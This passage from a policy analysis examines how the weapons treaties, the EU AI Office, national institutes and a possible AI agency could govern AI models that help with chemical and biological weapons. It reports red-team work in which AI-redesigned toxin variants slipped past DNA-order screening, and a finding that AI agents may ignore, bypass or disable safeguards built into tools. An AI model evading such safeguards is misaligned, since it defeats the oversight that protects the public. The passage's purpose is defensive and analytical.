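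To judge whether an AI model's answer removes a real obstacle to building a weapon, testers need to know where earlier state programmes and terrorist groups got stuck, and intelligence services keep much of this information classified. National institutes can bring in people with security clearances. Governments also tend to share intelligence on condition that the recipient does not pass it on, so an institute that sent its full findings to an international agency could lose access to that intelligence.

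The EU's code requires developers to give the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions "unless they are required by national security laws". If the US government classified an American company's results on a nerve agent, the Office could receive a report with its most important pages redacted. An international agency would have even less leverage if it had neither the Office's market of 27 countries nor its power to impose large fines.

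Nearly universal membership makes the problem worse, because if members had a right to compliance data, as OPCW members do, the agency would have to share dangerous results with governments that other members suspect of running weapons programmes. The agency could restrict the files to a small group of cleared staff, but its members would then have to choose which nationalities to include. The United States would probably send nothing sensitive if the group included Russians and Iranians, and if it excluded them, Russia and Iran could dismiss every finding as American.

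Secrecy also makes it harder for others to trust the results. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, wrongly told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. If a government is told that one of its companies has released a dangerous model, but is not allowed to see the tests, it can fairly ask for more than an assurance.

Institutes can share some of their expertise. They could teach testing methods, agree on a reporting format like the one GovAI proposes, and publish trials that use harmless materials, as Hong and colleagues did. Scientists at the International Dialogue on AI Safety in London in April 2026 asked states to recognise AI-enabled biological misuse as a common threat and to coordinate the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Neither step requires anyone to share instructions for making a weapon. An agency could also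 ask two national institutes that do not fully trust each other to run the same sealed test and report only the scores, but it would still need at least one of them to tell it when a score was alarming.

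## How each institution would treat a biological design tool

Suppose a university develops an AI model to design proteins for new medicines, such as a protein that attaches to a tumour or blocks a virus. The researchers train the model on public databases using about 10²¹ operations, publish a paper, and post the weights online for other laboratories. The model has learned which sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, tend to fold into stable shapes. Many toxins are also proteins, so someone could use the model to propose altered versions of a known toxin.

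The university is invented, but the case is fairly typical. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, nearly all of them released since September 2024, and universities built the vast majority of those with a known developer. Developers published the code needed to run 58 per cent of the models and the weights of 23 per cent. They kept fewer than 4 per cent behind an online interface, where they could check who was using them. Only 3.2 per cent had any documented safeguard, or 1.4 per cent excluding the leading language models. These counts may miss some safeguards, because they include only what developers wrote down and software did most of the reading.

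Most of these tools are probably harmless. In 2025 RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index meant to identify the dangerous ones. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the two organisations graded 57 state-of-the-art tools, marking 13 red for high concern and 15 amber for a closer look. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, adds that they chose the 57 from 1,131 tools, and that developers in 24 countries made them. More than 60 per cent of the red tools, or at least eight of the 13, were open source. The index grades what a tool can do and how easily people can get it, so a red grade is not evidence that anyone has misused the tool.

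### The protein model under the two treaties

Article I of the BWC does not ban the model, because a file of numbers is not an agent, a toxin or equipment designed to deliver one. The article would ban an altered toxin that someone made from the model's design in order to attack people.

Article III of the BWC comes closer to covering the release. Members promise not to transfer the banned items to any recipient, and not to help "any State, group of States or international organizations" to make or acquire them. But the university has transferred a design tool, not a toxin, and the promise not to help does not mention individuals. The CWC's promise is wider because it bars members from assisting "anyone" in a prohibited activity. For toxins, a critic of the release therefore has a better legal argument under the CWC, though still a weak one if the university had medicine in mind and no reason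 to suspect a particular user.

Article IV, the most useful provision, requires the government of the university's country to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the making of biological weapons on its territory. As with Article VII of the CWC, each government decides what is necessary, so the country could require a safety review before anyone publishes a powerful design tool but is not obliged to.

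A government that restricted such tools would face a complaint under Article X, which promises members the exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes. Poorer countries could fairly say that open models are the only ones their scientists can afford. As a possible compromise, Cassidy Nelson proposed in UNIDIR's *Panelists’ Recommendations* that members count cloud computing and secure access credits as assistance under that article. Scientists abroad could then use a sensitive model on a protected server without receiving the weights. Another panellist, Geoffrey Otim, wanted a common framework for AI design tools that aligned with the BWC and included agreed safety filters, levels of access and duties for developers. Both ideas would need consensus among BWC members, which has been hard to reach.

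The CWC applies to the protein model through its ban on toxic chemicals, which covers toxins, but its inspections would do little. Ricin is the only protein toxin on the schedules, and chemists might disagree about whether a heavily altered version still had to be declared as ricin. Under the general purpose criterion, that dispute would not affect the ban itself. But OPCW inspectors could not test the model, and the secretariat could only advise the researchers on safeguards, as it might advise a supplier of synthesis-planning tools.

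### Computing power and the legal thresholds

An AI agency that relied on computing power to identify models of concern would probably never learn of the protein model. The MIRI draft treaty does not regulate training below 10²² operations, and the university used a tenth of that. The university would also not need a declared data centre. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them, the most that the draft allows in one group without a declaration, could finish the training within a few days.

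Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, developers had to report on their security and safety testing if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained primarily on biological sequence data. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025, as Gibson Dunn's *Two Weeks In* records. Neither the EU's guidelines nor the MIRI draft has an equivalent threshold for biological data.

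| Training operations | Rule | Biological model of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | None | The university's protein model |
| 10²² | MIRI draft: approval and monitoring begin | ESM2-15B (at least 10²²) |
| 10²³ | EU: a model that generates language, or images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose; US order, now revoked: reporting on biological models | xTrimoPGLM-100B (6 × 10²³) |
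| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft: ban begins | ESM3-large |
| 10²⁵ | EU: presumption of systemic risk | None in Epoch AI's figures |
| 10²⁶ | US order, now revoked: reporting on all models | None in Epoch AI's figures |

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, exceeded the American threshold by a factor of six. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. The report also found that a developer could add every known protein sequence to a large language model's training data and still escape the lower threshold, because most of the data would still be text.

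Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, with a plausible range of two- to sixfold. If the university's later models followed that trend, one would pass 10²³ operations after about three and a half years.

Lower thresholds would not solve the problem, however. Epoch AI's larger survey concludes that a lack of good data limits biological models more than a lack of computing power does, perhaps especially for misuse. A small model trained on data from the right experiments could be more dangerous than a large one trained on a broad range of data. A threshold of 10²¹ would cover the university, but also many groups whose work has nothing to do with toxins or pathogens.

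In *AI and biosecurity* (2024), Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues suggested adding the type of data to the trigger. They would start with models trained using very large amounts of biological data and computing power, and with smaller models trained on especially sensitive data that is not widely accessible. This is a better rule than a single number, but it would still miss the protein model, because its researchers used public databases.

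### The protein model under EU law

The EU's duties fall on providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The protein model meets neither condition. A smaller model can qualify if it is unusually general and does a wide range of tasks well. But Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) gives weather modelling as an example of a defined task that probably falls outside the definition, and protein design looks similar.

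The AI Office therefore couldn't require the university to test the model under these rules, even if it learned about the toxin problem before the release. It also couldn't use its power to designate smaller models as systemic risks, because that power covers only general-purpose models.

### An agency that looks at capability

If the agency's founders chose a capability threshold instead, such as the ability to propose working variants of a toxin, the size of the training run would not matter. The university would be responsible for having the model tested, and the agency could ask for the results, safeguards or a delay. Of the five sets of rules, only this one gives an outsider a clear reason to examine the protein model before its release.

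There are more than a thousand biological design tools, too many for an agency to test thoroughly, and most university groups have no one who could test the tools they build. RAND is building an observatory that will track new tools, publish summaries and share detailed assessments only with trusted governments. It is also planning a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own models. An agency could use such a system to choose a few dozen tools a year for thorough testing, but it would depend on the observatory to notice the tools that need it.

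Biological design tools are hard to test because software can predict that an altered protein will fold correctly, but only a laboratory can show that it works, and nobody should make new toxins to grade a model. Testers can use harmless proteins instead to measure how well the tool redesigns proteins in general, but they would then have to judge how far the result applies to toxins. The threshold also needs different wording from the thresholds AI companies use for chatbots. Chatbot thresholds mostly concern help for beginners, whereas the main danger from a design tool is that it lets a trained scientist do something new.

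Timing matters more than the choice of test. Once the university has posted the weights, an agency could ask it and the hosting site to delete the file, which would stop casual users but not anyone who already had a copy. *The time window before biological AI spreads* therefore focuses on the period before release. The university could instead use managed access, which NTI, an American security organisation, describes as levels of access with checks on who the users are. It could run the model on its own server and give accounts to verified laboratories, but it would lose some users and have to pay someone to do the checks.

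### A genome model for viruses

Now suppose the university trains its model on genomes, including viral ones, to predict how a mutation changes a virus. Vaccine makers need such predictions to keep up with new variants. RAND lists this ability among those that earned tools a red grade, because an attacker could also use information about which mutations help a pandemic virus escape immunity.

The CWC mostly does not apply when a biological design tool is used to design a virus, because a virus harms people by multiplying inside them and is not a toxic chemical. The BWC covers both viruses and toxins intended for hostile use, but the OPCW, the only body with inspectors under either treaty, has no role in this most dangerous case.

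Genome models tend to be larger than the protein model in the example. If the tool were a genome model that took 10²⁴ operations to train, it would need approval under the MIRI draft, and a slightly larger one would be illegal unless the technical body treated it as medical technology. These rules are much stricter than anything in the treaties. They would also apply to a genome model trained only on plants.

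How EU law treats biological design tools is disputed. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, notes that ESM3-large, a protein model available in Europe, used ten times the computing power mentioned in the guidelines. It appears to fall outside the law because it generates protein sequences rather than human language. She argues that the AI Office could read "language" to include the letters of proteins and DNA, or accept that such models are general within biology. In her view, the research exemption would not help their developers much because it covers only models made solely for science.

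Her reading is reasonable, and the gap is strange in a law whose code of practice lists biological attacks as a systemic risk. But accepting her reading would achieve little by itself. Developers of general-purpose models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations have only basic duties, and open-source developers are exempt from most of the paperwork. The university would have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It would have to assess the danger of an attack only if the Commission then designated the model as a systemic risk. Hopkins notes that the criteria for designation include work with biological sequences, so the Commission could designate such models one at a time.

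Some developers remove the dangerous data themselves. Evo 2, a large open genome model, was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, but its developers left out viruses that infect human cells. As intended, this made the model noticeably worse at predictions about human viruses. However, anyone with the weights can train the model further on the missing data, which Epoch AI warns can restore the ability.

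Suppose the university also leaves viruses out of the training data, and a second laboratory then trains the model further on one family of them. The EU treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original computing power. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, that is about 3 × 10²³, far more than such training would usually need. The MIRI draft would not stop the laboratory either, unless it used more than 10²³ operations. The university would have met its duties, and the laboratory that made the dangerous version would have none. An agency with a capability threshold could hold the laboratory responsible, but someone would have to tell it that the modified model existed.

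### An assistant that operates the tools

In the last version, the university's protein model is unchanged, and a company sells a general-purpose assistant that can use it. A customer describes a goal in ordinary language. The assistant chooses a tool, prepares the input, runs the tool, explains the output and suggests what to do next. Without the assistant, the customer would have needed training in both biology and programming.

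Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes two dangers. An AI assistant may let people with less training use existing tools, and it may let experts combine tools to do things no single tool can. The brief cites a June 2026 RAND assessment in which AI agents could already do the initial work of choosing and operating several biological tools. This result is early and covers software tasks, not laboratory work. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* noted that there was no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a biological weapons project or obtaining materials for one.

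EU law applies most clearly here. If the company used more than 10²⁵ operations to train the assistant, it must assess the risk of biological attack, test the assistant and report to the AI Office. The university still has no duties, even though its tool supplies the ability that makes the assistant worrying. This gap is tolerable as long as the company tests the assistant with such tools attached, because testing it alone would measure its knowledge of biology and miss most of what it can do in practice.

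An agency with a capability threshold would have a similar problem with timing. The assistant could pass its test in January and cross the threshold in June without being retrained, because a university had published a better design tool. The agency would have to require new tests when important tools appear as well as when companies release new models.

An agency that counted computing power would examine the assistant during training, or forbid it, since the MIRI ceiling is lower than the EU's threshold. It would have no reason to act when somebody connected an existing assistant to a new tool, because connecting them takes almost no computing power.

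The treaties treat the assistant like any other help. If a customer uses it to make a toxin for an attack, both treaties require the customer's government to be able to prosecute, and the company's government must consider what to require of the company. If the customer wants a virus, only the BWC applies.

The company has an advantage over the university because, like Anthropic in its five cases, it can see the customer's requests, the tools the assistant runs and the results. The Frontier Model Forum wants monitoring to follow this whole sequence, because each request may look innocent by itself. The Forum also reports experimental work suggesting that safeguards inside a single tool are unlikely to be enough, since an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. Its members are the companies that would do the monitoring, so they have an interest in presenting themselves as well placed for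 it, but on this point they are probably right.

This advantage disappears if the assistant's weights are public too. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that refusals of dangerous biology questions vary widely between models, and that a handful of capable closed-weight models have the strongest safeguards. Those safeguards add little security if an equally capable open model answers the same questions.

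| | Protein design model | Virus genome model | Assistant that runs such tools | After public release of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Bans a hostile toxin, not the model; the home government must prevent misuse | The same, for a hostile virus | The same; the governments of the user and the company are responsible | National duties continue; no recall |
| CWC | Bans a hostile toxin; national law applies; no right to test the model | Does not cover viruses | Covers toxins and other chemicals only | The OPCW can deal with chemicals, not with copies of the model |
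| Agency triggered by computing power (MIRI figures) | Below 10²²: nothing to demand | Approval up to 10²⁴, then a ban, unless exempt | The company answers for training; adding a tool triggers nothing | No power over small further training runs |
| Agency triggered by capability | The university must test before release, if the agency knows of the model | The same, plus anyone who restores removed data | The company must test it with tools attached | Can warn governments, but not retrieve copies |
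| EU rules | Probably outside | Disputed; light duties unless the Commission designates it | Full safety duties above 10²⁵ | Can order withdrawal of a covered model, but not retrieve copies |

### Control at the point of ordering DNA

All five sets of rules are weak after release, but DNA orders offer another place to intervene. A protein model produces only a string of letters. To turn the letters into a protein, a laboratory needs DNA that encodes it, and many laboratories buy that DNA from specialist companies. The companies can use screening software to compare each order with sequences from known dangerous organisms and toxins, and hold back suspicious orders for a person to check. They can also check the customer, which *Beyond sequence similarity* treats as a separate safeguard. RAND calls screening a critical point of control because it happens when a digital design becomes physical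 material.

AI threatens this safeguard because a design tool can greatly change a protein's sequence while keeping its shape. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested how serious the problem was. Researchers from Microsoft, DNA companies and developers of screening software used open-source AI tools to produce more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins (Heise, *Study*), then ran the sequences through four screening systems. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

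Thousands of the variants passed undetected, and the researchers found that not all of the tools could recognise redesigned sequences reliably. The developers then repaired their software. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports an average detection rate of 97 per cent after the repair, among variants rated by computer as more likely to work. Many of the missed proteins might do nothing, so this does not mean that 3 per cent of attacks would succeed. The researchers' summary gives no average for the original software, so the figure also doesn't show how much the repair improved detection.

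A follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), gave the repaired software a harder test, using only short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two of the four tools performed well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too much and the other raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. The paper cites laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that current design tools struggle to produce a protein that both works and looks different enough to escape detection. The researchers expect screening by similarity to fail if future tools can do this. Software that predicts what a sequence does would then have to replace it, but that software is not ready for use.

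For the protein model and the genome model, screening is the stronger control. It works regardless of who built the tool, how little computing power they used or how many people have copied it. It applies to companies that already know their customers' names and addresses. It also leaves the university free to publish, which matters because designed proteins can also detect viruses and treat infections. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* mentions proteins that researchers have already designed to bind to influenza and the virus that causes Covid-19.

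Screening DNA orders does nothing about nerve agents or small toxins such as saxitoxin, which chemists can make without ordering a gene. A state weapons programme can also avoid screening by making its own DNA, as can a laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser, unless the law requires the machine to screen sequences. Control of the model does not share these limits, so it is still worth having. The company may also notice a dangerous plan long before anyone places an order.

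### Who could require screening

In June 2026 there was no European law on purchases of synthetic DNA, according to Euronews (2026). The Commission has proposed one as part of its Biotech Act. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* explains that the proposal would require screening and reporting for high-risk products and cover benchtop machines, and that a new advisory group on biosecurity would watch for risks from AI models in biology. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the proposal. Britain, the United States and New Zealand have also put forward guidance or legislation, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*.

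National rules alone leave a gap because, as RAND warns, customers can take their orders to suppliers or countries with weaker checks. Companies that screen carefully bear the cost themselves while everyone shares the benefit, so each company has a reason to screen less. An EU law would set one standard for 27 countries, and suppliers elsewhere might follow it to sell there, but it could not stop a supplier outside the EU from serving a customer outside the EU.

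BWC members have the best legal basis for a worldwide rule. At a review conference they could agree that the "necessary measures" in Article IV include screening of DNA orders, without amending the treaty or giving anyone the right to inspect a company. Each government would then pass its own law. The consensus rule that has delayed the Working Group also applies here, though screening requires less of governments than inspections do. Members' next chance to agree on this is the 2027 conference.

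Members would also have to agree on what the software should look for. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that when NIST, the American standards institute, sent a test set to developers of screening tools, every tool caught more than 95 per cent of the sequences of concern. The remaining disagreements came largely from differences in method and in the definition of a sequence of concern. A shared definition would require some kind of list, which the BWC deliberately lacks, and members might fear that a list would narrow the ban. The CWC deals with the same problem by stating that its schedules do not define a chemical weapon, and BWC members could adopt similar wording.

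The Security Council could bind every state at once by extending Resolution 1540 to DNA orders, if no permanent member vetoed it. The OPCW's Conference could adopt a recommendation by a two-thirds vote, but only for toxins, not viruses.

An AI agency is poorly placed to make the rule because its founders would have to extend its mandate to companies that sell DNA, which are not AI developers. It could do a narrower job that no treaty body can do at present, which is to test new design tools against the screening software. Each new tool may make the software less effective, and the agency could find this out before an attacker does and privately warn the software's developers. It would not have to store the hazardous results itself. Wittmann and colleagues left theirs with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva organisation that decides who may see them.

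## Four ways to divide the work

Four arrangements cover the main options for dividing the six tasks of a chemical and biological weapons mandate. A new AI agency could take on all six. It could limit itself to setting standards for developers and testing their models, while treaty members interpret the bans and the existing bodies investigate suspected weapons. The treaty bodies could lead instead and hire people who understand AI. Or states could do without a global agency and rely on national regulators and testing institutes that work with the treaty bodies.

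The table shows who would do each task. "UN mechanism" stands for the Secretary-General's Mechanism for investigating alleged use.

| Task | One agency for everything | Agency tests, treaty bodies judge | Treaty bodies lead | No global agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Agency | Agency, after consulting the OPCW and BWC members | OPCW for chemicals; BWC members for biology | National regulators and the EU |
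| Testing models | Agency | Agency | OPCW for chemicals; nobody yet for biology | National institutes and the EU's AI Office |
| Holding dangerous information | Agency | Agency | OPCW for chemicals; nobody yet for biology | National institutes and the AI Office |
| Interpreting the bans | Agency, alongside treaty members | Treaty members | Treaty members | Treaty members |
| Verifying and investigating | Agency, alongside the OPCW and UN mechanism | Agency checks developers; OPCW and UN mechanism investigate weapons | OPCW and UN mechanism | National regulators check developers; OPCW and UN mechanism investigate weapons |
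| Helping states | Agency | Agency on AI; OPCW and ISU on weapons | OPCW and ISU | OPCW, ISU and donor governments |

Suppose a developer plans to release a general-purpose model in three weeks. Its own tests, run with the safeguards off, show that the model has crossed a threshold. In the chemical version, the model gives people with little training real help in making a nerve agent. In the biological version, it helps a trained biologist make a virus spread more easily. The developer reports the result. Nobody has made anything yet, so an investigator would have no site to visit and no samples to take.

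### One agency for everything

With a single agency, developers would report to one place for both chemical and biological weapons risks. One model can cross both thresholds, and the agency's chemists, virologists and engineers could examine it together instead of requesting access separately. The agency would also fill a gap in biology, where no treaty body can currently examine a model for weapons risk.

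Nobody appears to have argued in print for giving an AI agency all six tasks. The Elders come nearest. In their appeal for a new global architecture for AI, they wrote that no existing agency "has the mandate and expertise to do all this", but they were writing about AI in general, including sharing its benefits with poorer countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which recommends a treaty on advanced AI, lists the creation of CBRN weapons among the risks, but listing a risk does not settle who should inspect chemical plants.

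The plan works badly for chemicals. The agency's founders could not take powers away from the OPCW, since only CWC members can amend their treaty and a single vote against blocks an amendment. The OPCW would keep inspecting, and its members would keep interpreting the ban. The agency would become a second chemical weapons body, with no inspectors at first and probably fewer members, and the two could give different answers about the same research project.

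A supporter could reply that the agency should hold the whole mandate only in biology, where no inspectorate exists. This would avoid most of the duplication but would not solve the problem of interpretation, because BWC members outside the agency would have no reason to accept its rulings.

In the example, the agency's staff would receive the developer's report and repeat the tests. The founding text would determine who else saw the results. Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese governments would get everything, while other founders might limit access to a few cleared officials. The agency could order a delay if its members had given it that power. In the chemical version, it would also want customs officers and suppliers to look out for unusual purchases of ingredients. The OPCW already has contacts with the national authorities that could arrange this, and the agency would have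 to use those contacts or build its own. In the biological version, it would need similar contacts with companies that sell synthetic DNA.

If the developer's government told it to ignore the order, the agency could report this to its members and perhaps to the Security Council. The IAEA works this way, and Wasil and colleagues describe how its report on Iran's secret nuclear work led to UN sanctions. But the developer would most likely be based in the United States or China, which, unlike Iran, can veto Council action.

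### The agency tests, the treaty bodies judge

Delaying a release does not require interpreting a treaty, because a model can be too dangerous to sell even if neither convention bans it. Testers could therefore decide within the three weeks, and treaty members could take as long as they needed over harder questions, such as when a developer's help counts as prohibited assistance. This is the best reason to split the mandate, since it gives the urgent work to the testers, who have the access and the engineers.

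No published proposal seems to set out this division in full, though two texts come close. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, wants developers to be legally required to submit their CBRN test results to an outside body with the expertise to assess them, and wants formal channels between developers and the OPCW. He started from a job advertisement in which Anthropic asked for at least five years' experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence. He thinks people in such jobs do much the same work as treaty verification officers but answer to a company's board. Sofi does not say whether the outside body should be a new AI agency.

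The other text is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose signatories include Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW. It asks governments for an international agreement on things that AI must never do, and says these limits should "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks". That wording fits a split mandate, but it would also fit an OPCW that did more of the work itself.

Critics could say that testing is hard to separate from judging. Deciding whether a model's advice on nerve agents is dangerous takes weapons expertise, because it requires knowing which steps attackers usually fail at. To meet this objection, the agency could borrow chemists from the OPCW, who would bring their knowledge but not their organisation's legal authority. This works less well for biology, which has no equivalent organisation.

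The chemical version of the incident would run fairly smoothly. The developer would notify the agency and its own government. Agency staff would repeat the tests, and two or three OPCW chemists would read the model's answers on the agency's premises and take nothing home. If they confirmed the result, the agency would ask for a delay, or order one if it could, until the developer had repaired the safeguards and passed a second test. It would then tell the OPCW's director-general which broad class of chemical was involved and what national authorities should watch for. It would leave out the model's answers, because CWC members might be entitled to see whatever the secretariat held.

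In the biological version, the agency would have to find its own virologists. It could write to the ISU in Geneva, but the next annual meeting of BWC members might be months away, so in practice the agency would decide alone. BWC members would learn about the decision later, in general terms, perhaps through the science committee if they create it.

The difference grows if the developer's government refuses, because a government that expected criticism would have much less to fear under the BWC than under the CWC. For chemicals, another CWC member could ask for an explanation through the OPCW's Executive Council, where no country has a veto. The Council could not stop the release, but the government would have to explain to the Council's 41 members why it was letting a company sell help with nerve agents. For biology, other governments could go to the Security Council or ask for consultations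 under the BWC, which ended without agreement when Russia tried them in 2022.

### The treaty bodies lead

States could begin this arrangement without founding a new organization. The United States, China and Russia already belong to both treaties, so governments would not first have to settle who joins, who votes and where to put the headquarters. The American objection to new global structures would not apply directly to a larger staff at the OPCW, although the United States might well object to what that staff wanted to examine.

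This option has more published support than the first two, at least for chemicals. In 2025, AiXist asked CWC members to take proactive measures against AI-driven threats. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on models with public weights, suggests that the OPCW and a UN working group on biological risk could develop common benchmarks, convene AI researchers, and pool experts, emergency funding and data from their members. Sofi's channels between the OPCW and developers would also fit this option. The OPCW's working group was more cautious. None of the 16 recommendations in the OPCW report gives the organisation a role in testing frontier models or a right to be told about a dangerous one.

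In biology, the published ideas are mostly about using AI to support the Biological Weapons Convention. SIPRI (2026) sees a role for AI in overseeing laboratories, controlling exports and improving members' reports. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that the American plan cannot create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, though it could build trust by helping them compare information. Neither idea includes giving treaty officials in Geneva the power to test chatbots.

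The main objection for chemicals is practical. The OPCW was due to suspend some operations on 1 December for lack of money, and it would have to compete with AI companies for engineers. It would also examine only the chemistry of a general-purpose model, so the developer would have to give another body access to test everything else. A defender could answer that developers could run any large tests themselves, once OPCW scientists had approved them, and a team of perhaps ten could check the results. Donors could pay for the team, as the United States and the EU paid for the working group. This answer would not work for biology, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no secretariat that could house such a team.

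In the chemical version of the incident, the developer would probably tell its own government first, since nothing obliges it to contact the OPCW. The government's CWC office could pass a summary to the OPCW, whose chemists could advise on whether the danger was real. Only the government could demand a delay, under whatever law it had passed to carry out Article VII. If the government refused to, other members could question it in the Council, but they could go further only if they thought it had broken the CWC. The members suspended some of Syria's treaty rights after it used chemical weapons, as Wasil and colleagues note, but a government that allowed a product launch would have done nothing comparable.

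In the biological version, the developer's government could inform the ISU or keep quiet. The ISU could not examine the model, protect the evidence from other members or ask for a delay. If the government allowed the release, the matter would end there unless another country took it to the Security Council. For viruses, an arrangement led by the treaty bodies would currently leave the decision to the developer's government.

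### National institutes without a global agency

The British and American institutes already test models, and they can recruit people with security clearances and keep the most dangerous findings in one country. The EU already has legal powers. That experience is very useful in an emergency with a three-week deadline, and a new agency would need years to match it.

American officials made much the same case for national expertise to the Security Council. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) makes a more detailed one. It came out of a dialogue between American, Chinese and other experts, which CNAS, an American think tank, co-hosts without endorsing the results. The recommendations ask each government to name one institution as its official contact on AI and biology, build its own capacity for adversarial testing, and set capability-based standards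 for testing models before release. Organisations from the United States, China, India and several other countries endorsed them. They also ask governments to explore international agreements and institutions, and to consider a scientific support mechanism for the BWC.

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, has proposed a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks that would keep national systems and add common testing standards and a register of dangerous incidents. According to ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the launch in Geneva in July 2026, chemical and biological weapons are one of the compact's four categories of risk. The group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, suggested treating models as high-risk once their training uses 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. This threshold is roughly a hundred times more than the largest known biological models have used, so a compact with only that trigger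 would not cover biological design tools.

A national system is weak because each government would judge companies from its own country, perhaps including one that supplies its army. Most countries have no testing institute and would know only what the testing countries chose to tell them. Defenders of a national system can point to growing cooperation between testers. NTI and Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China and Singapore, have launched a working group of evaluators from China, the EU, Britain and the United States. They want shared terms and a minimum standard for reporting results, so that differences between test set-ups are not mistaken for differences between models. But members will not exchange test questions, evaluation data or model weights, according to NTI (2026). A country without an institute might understand the published results better but still be unable to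 check them.

The developer in the example would tell its own government and the national testing institute, if one existed. The institute could see the full evidence. Whether anyone could demand a delay would depend on where the company was based and where it wanted to sell. The EU could restrict the model in Europe. The American testing framework is voluntary and covers hacking, so Washington would have to persuade the company or find another legal power.

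The government's CWC office might pass the chemical result to the OPCW. A biological result would more likely go to close allies through intelligence channels. The Korea Times reported that the notification system Washington and Beijing discussed before their September summit would cover AI incidents that rise to a national security level. A test result on an unreleased model may not count as an incident.

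If the developer's government did nothing, other countries could still act through their own markets. The Strategic Foresight Group wants importing countries to use their purchasing, market size and minerals as bargaining power, and to keep out dangerous models. A large bloc could make this work against a company that sells access through its own servers. It would not help if the company published the model's weights, because an attacker could download them without an import licence.

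### Lending experts

The simplest link between an AI agency and the treaty bodies is a standing agreement to lend staff, like the ones that supplied inspectors for Syria. An OPCW chemist on a six-month loan to the agency could write test questions and judge answers, and an agency engineer on loan to the OPCW could teach inspectors what a model's records contain. The agreement should specify which body's secrecy rules apply to the person on loan, and for how long after the loan ends.

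Biology needs a different source of experts. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) records the simulation the partnership ran in Trieste. The partnership is a network of about 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, and it could nominate virologists from many countries. But they would come as individuals and would not represent anyone in Geneva.

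Borrowed experts would also need legal protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that researchers who study how much AI helps with weapons may inadvertently break national security laws or even the two treaties. It says the legal risk is greatest in trials where people carry out real procedures, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks such as growing low-risk bacteria. Treaty members could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing that certain tests done for protective purposes are lawful under stated conditions, and their agreement would carry more authority than an AI agency's assurance. CWC members could adopt such an agreement by vote, while BWC members would need consensus.

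### A shared secure laboratory

A joint laboratory could contain computers cut off from the internet, on which testers run a model without its safeguards, and benches for experiments with harmless substances. It would save each organisation from building its own. INHR/CNAS would want limits on the experiments. They advise against confirming a risk in the laboratory when doing so could create something dangerous, and suggest using safe substitutes instead.

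The AI agency should own the laboratory and let OPCW staff work in it. If the OPCW owned the laboratory, all 193 member governments might end up with the results, whereas the founders of an AI agency could write a stricter rule on sharing them from the start. Developers may still refuse to send model weights to a laboratory abroad. The testers could instead run the tests on the developer's servers, but then the developer might see the secret questions.

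Chemists and biologists could share the computers but should keep separate archives, because a thief who got into a shared archive would have both sets of results, and the chemists don't need to read about viruses.

### A duty to refer cases

The agency's founding text could require it to pass on certain findings. The text should separate findings about dangerous models from findings about suspected weapons projects, because they should go to different recipients. When a model crosses a threshold, the treaty bodies need a general warning. When a developer's records suggest that a particular person or institute is trying to make a weapon, police may need names and dates within hours. Referring every suspicious finding would overwhelm the recipients, since Anthropic alone found about 35 projects of possible concern in a month.

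For chemicals, the warning could go to the OPCW's director-general. The secretariat cannot open an investigation on its own initiative, so a member government would have to take the matter further. The OPCW could also have a duty to consult the agency. If its laboratories found an unfamiliar poison after an attack, they could ask the agency whether existing models readily propose it, which might help show how the attacker came to choose it.

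For biology, the founders would have to name a recipient for the agency's notices that does not yet exist, or make do with the BWC's Implementation Support Unit. The Secretary-General's Mechanism covers the alleged use of a biological weapon, but not a model that could help make one. Until BWC members create their science committee, the agency could send a short notice to all of them at once. The notice should name the type of risk but not the virus, since it would also reach any government with a secret weapons programme.

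### Joint thresholds

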